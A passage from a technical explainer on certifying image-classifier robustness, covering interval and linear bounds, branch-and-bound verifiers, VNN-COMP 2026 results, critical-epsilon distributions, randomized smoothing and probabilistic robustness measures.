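| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| m | −0.1 | 0.3 |

A positive lower bound on m would prove that the label stays correct. Here the bound is negative, so the method doesn't prove robustness. The network is still robust, because the pixels can differ by at most 0.2, which leaves a margin of at least 0.1.

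The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. h₁ reaches 0.2 only when the first pixel is at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when these values are swapped. For a budget ε, the interval bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε. Interval bounds therefore prove robustness only for budgets below 0.075, half the true radius of 0.15. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

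### Branch-and-bound

Splitting the problem into cases can give tighter bounds than intervals alone. In the example, either x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ ≤ x₂. In the first case h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.1. The second case is the same with the pixels swapped. Every permitted image falls under at least one case, so the two bounds together prove the network is robust.

Branch-and-bound applies this idea to larger networks. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and treats "active" and "inactive" as separate cases. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in a case, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits it again on another ReLU. Once it has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and the verifier can find the exact minimum margin. Better bounds save time because they finish cases earlier and leave fewer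 ReLUs undecided.

Modern verifiers therefore use linear formulas instead of plain intervals. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1, the straight line through the two end points. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The pixel terms cancel, which proves without any case splitting that the margin is at least 0.1. On larger networks the linear bounds are somewhat loose, so verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine them with branch-and-bound and run many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

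A verifier can also divide the problem into cases by which pixels change, rather than by ReLU. Under ℓ0, an attacker who may change five pixels of an MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels to choose from. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) first bounds the margin for a large group of these sets together. If that fails, it divides the group, for example by fixing one of the changed pixels, and it uses an exact solver only when it has fixed all five. It proved robustness for 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier verifier.

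### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier can also end with "unknown", as interval bound propagation did in the example. Both kinds are supposed to be sound, which means that they never report a proof when an adversarial example exists. (Certificates based on random noise are different, since they hold only with a stated probability.)

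Complete verifiers can take exponential time, while incomplete ones lose precision as networks get deeper or perturbation budgets get larger (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*). A complete verifier with a time limit can also end without an answer, so the distinction matters less in practice.

One sound proof is enough to certify an image, so a tester can try several verifiers on it. *Cascading Robustness Verification* runs a fast incomplete verifier first, then a slower, tighter one only on the images the first could not certify. On one MNIST network, the slower verifier alone certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, and the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. The combination certified more images because the slower verifier sometimes failed to reach a solution on images that the fast one could certify.

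### Certified accuracy

The true adversarial accuracy lies between certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a proof, and the accuracy under attack. For the MNIST network above, it was between 36% and 48%. The interval was much narrower for a CIFAR-10 network that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. At 2/255, its certified accuracy was 65.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.39%, a gap of 3.3 points.

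They trained this network, the student, with the help of an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. The teacher's results look very different:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The teacher is probably the more robust of the two, but its certified accuracy is given as "about 0%" because the verifier could not prove it robust on any of ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, and a network with a certified accuracy of 25% would still produce no successes in ten about 6% of the time. Still, a low certified accuracy may only mean that a network is hard to analyse.

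Certified training makes a network easier to analyse by including the bounds in the training loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the best recent methods combine the loss on adversarial examples, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with an upper bound from interval propagation. Although interval bounds are loose, they work better in training than tighter ones, apparently because they change more smoothly as the weights change.

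The weight on the interval term determines how easy the proofs are. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply. A network with higher certified accuracy than another can therefore have lower true adversarial accuracy.

The time limit can cause the same problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six networks made with certified training. They allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with time-outs on 6.58% of the images. A wider network had 60.28%, with time-outs on 14.33%. If all the images that timed out were robust,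 the true figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network could be more robust. The six networks had 2,994 time-outs in total, which at 1,000 seconds each is almost 35 days of computation.

### The critical ε of an input

A verifier checks one budget at a time, but running it repeatedly in a binary search can locate the robustness radius. Binary search works because a proof at one budget also covers every smaller budget, and an adversarial example at one budget is also permitted at every larger one.

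For the two-pixel image, suppose the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.32. A complete verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.16, then proves robustness at 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14. After these four queries, the radius must be between 0.14 and 0.16. With interval bounds alone, the same search would fail to prove robustness at 0.16 and 0.08, then succeed at 0.04 and 0.06. The certified radius would be 0.06, which is a valid lower bound but less than half the true radius.

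Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, define critical ε as the largest perturbation size up to which the label is provably correct. In theory this is the robustness radius, apart from an infinitesimal difference. In their experiments it is the largest value on a grid at which the verifier could prove robustness. If the verifier succeeds at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, they record 0.003. If it times out on some values in between, they still record the largest value at which it succeeded, so a time-out can only make the recorded critical ε too small.

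Some queries take seconds and others hours, which makes ordinary binary search slow. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which runs k queries at once and divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts. Suppose that it tests 0.1 and 0.2 together. If it finds an adversarial example at 0.1, it cancels the query at 0.2, and if it first gets a proof at 0.2, it cancels the query at 0.1. They compared five values of k on MNIST training images:

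| Queries at once (k) | Average queries per image | Processor time per image | Waiting time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Running two queries at once cut the waiting time by 31% and used 25% more processor time. Running eight was fastest but used 2.7 times as much processor time as running one. The search slowed down again with 16, which the researchers attribute to each query having less memory. All five versions found the same critical ε values.

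### Twelve MNIST networks

The main experiment used k = 2 on 12 fully connected ReLU networks that other verification studies had used. All had ordinary training, and their test accuracies ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, left out the misclassified ones, and searched 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour per query. This gave 2,301 critical ε values, which took about 3.5 hours of processor time each. Time-outs or other errors made the result less precise for only 61 of them.

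The ranking of the networks depended on the budget, as it did for the robustness curves in earlier sections. At a budget of 0.012, the network net was robust on all of its correctly classified training images, and relu_4_1024 was robust on 93% of its own. At 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

The researchers then tested whether these distributions are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal bell curve. A log-normal distribution has no negative values and has a long tail of large ones. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curves of the data and the log-normal distribution. At the 5% significance level, the test did not reject a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. They suggest that this may be related to the gradients of ordinary networks, which are also often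 close to log-normal, but they do not identify the cause.

This evidence is limited because the test has little power with so few images. With 100 values, it rejects the formula only if the largest distance exceeds about 14 percentage points, so a fitted curve could be 10 points off at some budget and still pass. With 400 values, the limit is about 7 points. When the researchers took 400 other training images for five of the networks, the log-normal fits no longer passed. They consider the test too strict for large samples of values that lie on a grid. The grid adds some error because many images share the same value, but the fits may also have failed because the data really depart from the formula.

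Bosman and colleagues report that an earlier study, by J. Liu and colleagues in 2023, found instead that the distributions for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks seemed to be normal. That study approximated the critical ε with an incomplete verifier, which underestimates the radius by different amounts on different images and so could change the shape of the distribution. The two studies also tested different networks, so both findings may be right for the networks concerned.

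The test found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, which suggests that the networks were not robust only around the images they were trained on. But with 100 images in each group, a difference of up to about 19 points between the curves would not have been significant. The mean critical ε was higher on the training images for ten networks, by 0.002 to 0.007, and equal for the other two. Since all the networks were tested on the same images, the first 100 training images may have been slightly easier.

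Bosman and colleagues also checked whether the same images are fragile for different networks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Between pairs of networks, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.82 on training images, with an average of 0.55, and averaged 0.39 on test images. Networks of similar architecture tended to agree more. An image that is easy to attack on one network is somewhat likely to be easy to attack on another, but measurements on one network don't reliably replace measurements on the other.

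### Using a fitted distribution

If the log-normal formula does hold, two numbers describe the whole robustness curve. They are the median critical ε and σ, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. The share of correctly classified inputs that are robust at budget ε is

Φ((ln median − ln ε) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the median critical ε is 0.02 and σ = 0.5, then at ε = 0.01 the logarithms of the median and ε differ by ln 2 = 0.693, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.386. Φ(1.386) is 0.917, so about 92% of the inputs have a critical ε above 0.01. At ε = 0.04, the result of the division is −1.386 and the share is about 8%. Multiplying these shares by a clean accuracy of 95%, for example, gives adversarial accuracies of 87% and 8%.

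The choice of formula matters most at the extremes. The table compares this log-normal distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean (0.0227) and standard deviation (0.0121):

| Budget ε | Robust share, log-normal | Robust share, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.7% | 92.8% |
| 0.01 | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| 0.04 | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.08 | 0.3% | 0.0001% |

The normal distribution also gives 3% of the inputs a negative critical ε, which is impossible.

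Bosman and colleagues hope that such fits will let testers judge a network from a small number of images. This is reasonable for budgets near the middle of the measured values and for new images from the same source, but unsafe for rare failures. For example, the log-normal fit predicts that 0.3% of inputs fail at a budget of 0.005. That is less than one image in a sample of 100, so the sample can't confirm the figure. A fit is also unreliable if many searches timed out, because the recorded values are then too small. A formula that suits one network may not suit the same network after a different kind of training.

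### Adversarial training and time-outs

Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurements on adversarially trained networks. On test images, the mean critical ε of one MNIST network rose from about 0.03 to 0.174 after training with FGSM and to 0.268 after training with PGD. For relu_4_1024, it rose from about 0.07 to 0.223 with FGSM and 0.290 with PGD. The whole distribution moved up, even for the images that were already the most robust. Most of the new distributions for these two networks failed the log-normal test.

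These means leave out misclassified images, which favours the PGD version of relu_4_1024 because it correctly classified only 77 of the 100 test images, while the FGSM version correctly classified all 100. If misclassified images count as zero, as in the mean radius defined earlier, both versions have a mean of 0.223.

Adversarial training also made verification much harder. On the first of these networks, the number of time-outs rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM and 178 with PGD. The problem was worse on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, even though the researchers switched to α,β-CROWN on graphics processors:

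- On the CIFAR-10 networks, between 19% and 62% of the test images produced no answer at any budget, because every query ran out of time or memory.
- On the convolutional GTSRB networks, 85% to 100% of the test images had at least one failed query between the largest proved budget and the smallest budget with an adversarial example. The average gap between these two budgets reached 0.048, or about 12/255, which is wider than the usual test budget of 8/255.

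The researchers left these networks out of the rest of the analysis, so the log-normal result applies mainly to small MNIST networks with ordinary training. They state that current verifiers don't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

### Verifying many inputs at once

Testers usually verify one image at a time, although the network performs similar calculations on many images of the same class. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier, BaVerLy, that verifies small groups of images together. Grouping images by their pixels wouldn't work well, because even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in ℓ∞, far more than a typical perturbation budget. A region that covers both would include many images that aren't within the budget of either one.

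BaVerLy first calculates bounds for each image separately up to a layer in the middle of the network. It then merges images of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs and tries to prove them all robust at once. If this fails, the solver identifies one image that may not be robust. BaVerLy analyses that image separately and continues with the rest of the group, reusing the earlier calculations. It also adjusts the group size during the run to find what works best. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and at best it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. This makes larger test sets practical, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially for a difficult image.

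### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

A proof that no adversarial example exists may be false for the network as it actually runs, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round after every operation. Rounding can also make the result depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 1 gives 1. If the margin between two logits is close to zero, such differences can change the predicted label, so an adversarial example that works in one program may fail in another.

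The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, had to change its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that met the specification within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample valid only under the relaxed version. In 2026 the altered input had to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers computed the network's output with one fixed program. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use it as evidence against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the program that runs the network.

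Other wrong verdicts come from ordinary bugs, which can go unnoticed when a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of test problems help detect these bugs. One encodes 100 instances of 3-SAT, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks, so the right answers are known in advance. The encoding is much like the construction in the first section. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks have trouble finding.

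### Results of the 2026 competition

The organisers presented the results in July 2026. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect result. They then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set of problems received 100. The top four of the 13 tools in the main track were:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
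|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The best tools again combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from their instructions. An early version of Agate gave 955 incorrect results and scored zero.

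Besides false proofs, the last column counts cases in which a tool reported an adversarial example but did not supply it. It may also leave out false proofs that nobody has discovered. In the long term, the organisers want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Global robustness

Each of these proofs covers the neighbourhood of a particular test image. If the test images are a random sample, certified accuracy on them also estimates certified accuracy over the whole data distribution. Melis and colleagues' figure of 65.08%, measured on 10,000 images, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points. This estimate doesn't guarantee robustness around any particular new image. A proof covering every possible input would certify global robustness, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that global verifiers can't handle networks as large as local verifiers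 can.

A strict version is also impossible for any useful classifier because, as explained under astuteness, some inputs always lie next to a decision boundary. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a statistical certificate in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They describe the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a class by drawing random values. For each example, they estimate the share of altered versions within the budget that the network misclassifies. The example counts as robust if this share is no higher than a threshold t. Their cumulative robustness curve plots the proportion of robust examples against t.

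The guarantee is that the estimated proportion is close to the true one with high probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at most a with probability 1 − δ requires about ln(2/δ) / (2a²) examples. With 95% probability, an error of at most one percentage point requires about 18,400 examples, and an error of at most five points requires about 740. The calculation assumes that the verdict on each example is correct, which is difficult to ensure when wrong answers are very rare. Li and colleagues use a special sampling method for such cases.

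This certificate covers inputs outside the test set, but it is weaker than the proofs above. It applies to the examples that the probabilistic program generates, which may differ from real inputs. Also, unless t is zero, an example can count as robust even if adversarial examples make up a small share of its neighbourhood.

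## Random sampling around each input

Suppose a tester makes 100,000 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and finds that a network labels all of them correctly. If p is the probability that the network labels a fresh noisy copy correctly, the chance of this result is p^100,000. That chance is below 0.1% unless p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The tester can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.00007.

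For the network itself, this result covers only random noise. An adversarial example may still exist very close to the image, because random noise is a much weaker test than an attack when an image has thousands of entries. But the same 100,000 answers give a stronger guarantee for a second classifier, which predicts whichever label the network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every entry, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below about 3.8σ can change the second classifier's prediction.

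Turning a network into such a vote is called randomized smoothing. The original network is the base classifier, and the vote is the smoothed classifier.

### Why the vote is robust

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The radius is 1.28σ when p is 0.9, 2.33σ when p is 0.99 and 3.09σ when p is 0.999.

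Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and that the image shows a cat. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote is still "cat" if the base classifier labels more than half of the moved cloud "cat". We know only that the base classifier labels a share p of the original cloud correctly, so we have to consider the worst classifier that fits this description.

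That classifier makes errors on a share 1 − p of the original cloud. These errors are most common in the moved cloud when they fall on the points with the highest ratio of likelihood under the moved cloud to likelihood under the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore assigns "dog" to every point beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and "cat" to every other point.

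To cut off a share 1 − p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The alteration moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of "cat" answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This bound is above one half when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, the limit on ‖δ‖ is 1.16, and a change of size 0.5 leaves at least about 91% of the votes for "cat". The argument makes no assumption about the network's architecture, so it works for networks of any size.

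Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, since the base classifier might be the worst one with that p, though it usually isn't. In the two-pixel image from the previous section, both pixels have a brightness of 0.5 and the network outputs "uniform" if they differ by less than 0.3. With σ = 0.1, the network labels 96.6% of noisy copies correctly, which gives a certified radius of 0.183. The smoothed classifier's true ℓ2 radius is about 0.212. The certified radius is smaller because the errors lie on two opposite sides of the image, and an alteration can move the cloud of noisy copies towards only one of them.

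### The sampling procedure

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it separately for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

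The second step needs new copies because a label chosen for being common in one sample tends to look more common there than it really is. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ instead of 2.33σ. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, unlike the proofs in the previous section.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if the network never makes a mistake, n copies can't certify more than σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on noisy images, as reported in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*:

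| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. They don't show that the networks have adversarial examples at those distances.

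The noise is far larger than the alterations it protects against. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of about 14, while the certified radius is at most 0.95. A network trained only on clean images would recognise few such noisy copies, so the base classifier needs training on noisy images. The guarantee is also weaker in other norms. An ℓ2 radius of 0.95 covers every ℓ∞ alteration only up to a size of about 4.4/255, roughly half the size usually tested.

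On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so they tested only 500. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close.

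With more than two labels, the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) treats all the wrong labels as one, which gives a smaller radius than necessary when the errors are spread over many of them. If the second most likely label has probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.45 and q = 0.2 this gives 0.36σ, whereas the simpler formula certifies nothing because p is below one half. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the better formula needs confidence bounds on several probabilities at once. Some earlier work divided the permitted risk of error incorrectly between these bounds, so its certificates could be wrong more often than stated. Dividing the risk by the number of labels is safe, but it makes the bounds much looser with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. They tighten the bounds by merging the rare labels into a few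 groups.

### The average certified radius

Researchers often compare smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, which is the mean robustness radius computed from certified values instead of true ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues, whose critique of this measure is cited above, reviewed smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten papers that customised the model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on the average certified radius alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

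A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, distorts this measure as it does the mean radius. Its certified radius is always at the sampling limit on the one class it gets right, so its average certified radius grows without bound as the tester draws more copies.

Sun and colleagues compare it with a useful classifier on a data set with two equally common classes. The useful classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. With σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, the average certified radii are as follows (the last row applies the same formulas to the usual number of copies):

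| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier leads at 50, falls behind at 100 and leads again from 200 onwards, although neither classifier changes between the rows. The useful classifier's radius can't rise above Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps growing on half of the images.

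Improvements on easy images also raise the measure far more than improvements on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. The radius grows by 2.5σ per unit of p near p = 0.5, and by more than 3,500σ per unit at the limit for 100,000 copies. An image with p below one half adds nothing, so a designer who wants a high average has no reason to raise its p from 0.1 to 0.4.

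To test whether this bias accounts for published progress, Sun and colleagues built a training method that exploits it. They discarded the hard images partway through training, showed the network the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that would still cause errors on those. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the average certified radius rose from 0.534 with plain noise training to 0.844, higher than any earlier method they tested. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. The best earlier method, CAT-RS, showed the same pattern, with an average radius of 0.815 and 43.2% accuracy at radius 0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these methods made real progress at large radii, but the average hides the loss of accuracy at small radii.

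The proposed replacement is the distribution of p over the test images, estimated with a large number of copies. If one model has a larger share of images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of copies. For a fixed σ, this distribution gives the same information as the certified accuracy curve, since a radius r corresponds to p = Φ(r/σ). The distribution avoids the sampling limit, but two distributions can cross, as two robustness curves can. When models use different σ, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius.

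### Probabilistic robustness

The probability p is also a measure in its own right, without any vote. The probabilistic robustness of an input x with label y is

PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = y],

where δ is a random perturbation from a stated distribution. Smoothing requires a distribution with a known effect on the vote, such as the Gaussian. Here the tester can choose any distribution, and many studies draw each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε.

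These failure probabilities can be averaged over a test set. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses quantile accuracy, the share of inputs whose failure probability is at most a tolerance ρ. If one network labels 98% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, and another labels all copies correctly for 98% of the images and none for the rest, both have an average failure probability of 2%. With ρ = 0.01, however, the quantile accuracy is 0% for the first network and 98% for the second.

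Definitions differ in what they count as a failure. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, ignore the network's low-confidence errors because a safety-critical system would warn its operator in such cases. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw pairs of nearby inputs from the data distribution and ask how often the outputs differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

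### Estimating very small failure probabilities

Plain sampling works well when failures are common. If a network fails on 1% of noisy copies, 10,000 copies yield about 100 failures and an estimate that is typically within 10% of the truth. For the same precision at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the tester needs about 100 million copies. To show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁹, the tester needs 6.9 billion copies with no failures. At one millisecond per copy, testing one image this way takes 80 days.

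Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. It needs a score for how close each copy is to failure, such as the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. A copy fails when its score reaches zero. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 noisy copies and calculate their scores.
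2. Set a level that the top 10% of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other 90% and replace them with duplicates of the survivors.
4. Move every copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level. A standard rule for accepting steps (Metropolis–Hastings) keeps the copies distributed like random noise that happens to score this high.
5. Repeat from the second step with the new copies until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares together.

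If six levels each keep 10% and 40% of the final copies have scores above zero, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 small steps per copy at each level, this takes about 600,000 runs of the network. If the steps make the copies nearly independent, the standard error is about 24% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 45 million runs to reach the same standard error. The final copies with scores above zero are also examples of failures that a developer can study.

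When the true probability is zero, the level approaches zero but never reaches it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. A result of zero doesn't prove that there are no failures, because if they lie in a small pocket surrounded by low scores, the copies may collect elsewhere and miss them.

Levy and Katz need only a few hundred copies. They record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label on each copy, fit a normal curve to these values and estimate the failure probability from its tail. The raw values fitted a normal curve for fewer than 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the rest, the method transforms the values to make them normal, and gives no answer if that fails. As with the log-normal fits in the previous section, the sample is too small to confirm that the curve is accurate in the tail.

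### Adversarial sparsity

Adversarial accuracy depends on whether any perturbation causes an error, and probabilistic robustness depends on how often a random perturbation does. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) looked for a measure between the two. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the error-causing perturbations around every image but would still have 0% adversarial accuracy, the same as an undefended network.

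Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is how large a part of the permitted region an attacker must be given for the attack to succeed. For ℓ2, they pick a random direction and let the attacker use only perturbations of length ε within a certain angle of it. The sparsity is the smallest angle that contains a perturbation that makes the classifier fail, averaged over random directions. For ℓ∞, they start from a random pattern that raises or lowers every entry by ε. The attacker may then change a limited number of randomly chosen entries, and the sparsity is the average number needed. In both cases, a higher value means that perturbations that make the classifier fail are harder to find.

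To estimate it, they run PGD within the restricted region and use binary search to find the smallest region in which it succeeds. They repeat this for 100 random directions per image and average over images that have an adversarial example, leaving out the robust ones. Some results for CIFAR-10 networks are:

| Network (ℓ∞, ε = 0.03) | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Sparsity (entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
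| Small network, undefended | 88% | 0% | 56.8 |
| Same, with JPEG compression of the input | 77.1% | 0% | 80.9 |
| Same, trained with RICAP augmentation | 92.2% | 0% | 105 |
| Small network, adversarial training | 80.97% | 47.19% | 277 |
| Large network, adversarial training (Rebuffi) | 89.16% | 65.83% | 202 |

RICAP, which patches parts of different training images together, nearly doubled the sparsity without adversarial training. Adversarial accuracy doesn't show this gain because it stays at zero. JPEG compression also raised the ℓ∞ sparsity but lowered the ℓ2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.161 radians. Olivier and Raj conclude that some defences that strong attacks have broken still remove some of the perturbations that cause errors. The gains could also be measurement error, because the restricted PGD attack can fail for the same reasons as ordinary PGD, and every such failure makes the measured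 sparsity too high.

The average in the last two rows covers only the images on which a network is vulnerable, so the large network's higher average does not show that it has more failing perturbations overall. The large network became robust on many images, probably those with few failing perturbations to begin with, and these dropped out of its average.

Sparsity depends on how the failing perturbations are arranged as well as how many there are. If they were scattered evenly over the patterns, each additional entry of sparsity would mean roughly half as many failing perturbations. Now suppose the network fails whenever one particular entry goes up. A random pattern already fails half the time. Otherwise, the attacker fails until it is allowed to change that entry, which takes 1,536 of the 3,072 entries on average. Averaging the two cases gives a sparsity of 768, almost three times the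 highest value in the table, even though half of all patterns fool the network. Olivier and Raj mention a similar case and recommend keeping adversarial accuracy as the main measure.

### PRBench

Adversarial training was designed for the worst case, but it might also help against random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 networks of ten architectures on seven data sets to compare it with methods designed for noise. The data sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CINIC-10, TinyImageNet and a 50-class part of ImageNet. The training methods fall into four groups:

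- Standard training on unaltered images.
- Six forms of adversarial training, among them PGD, TRADES and a new variant called KL-PGD.
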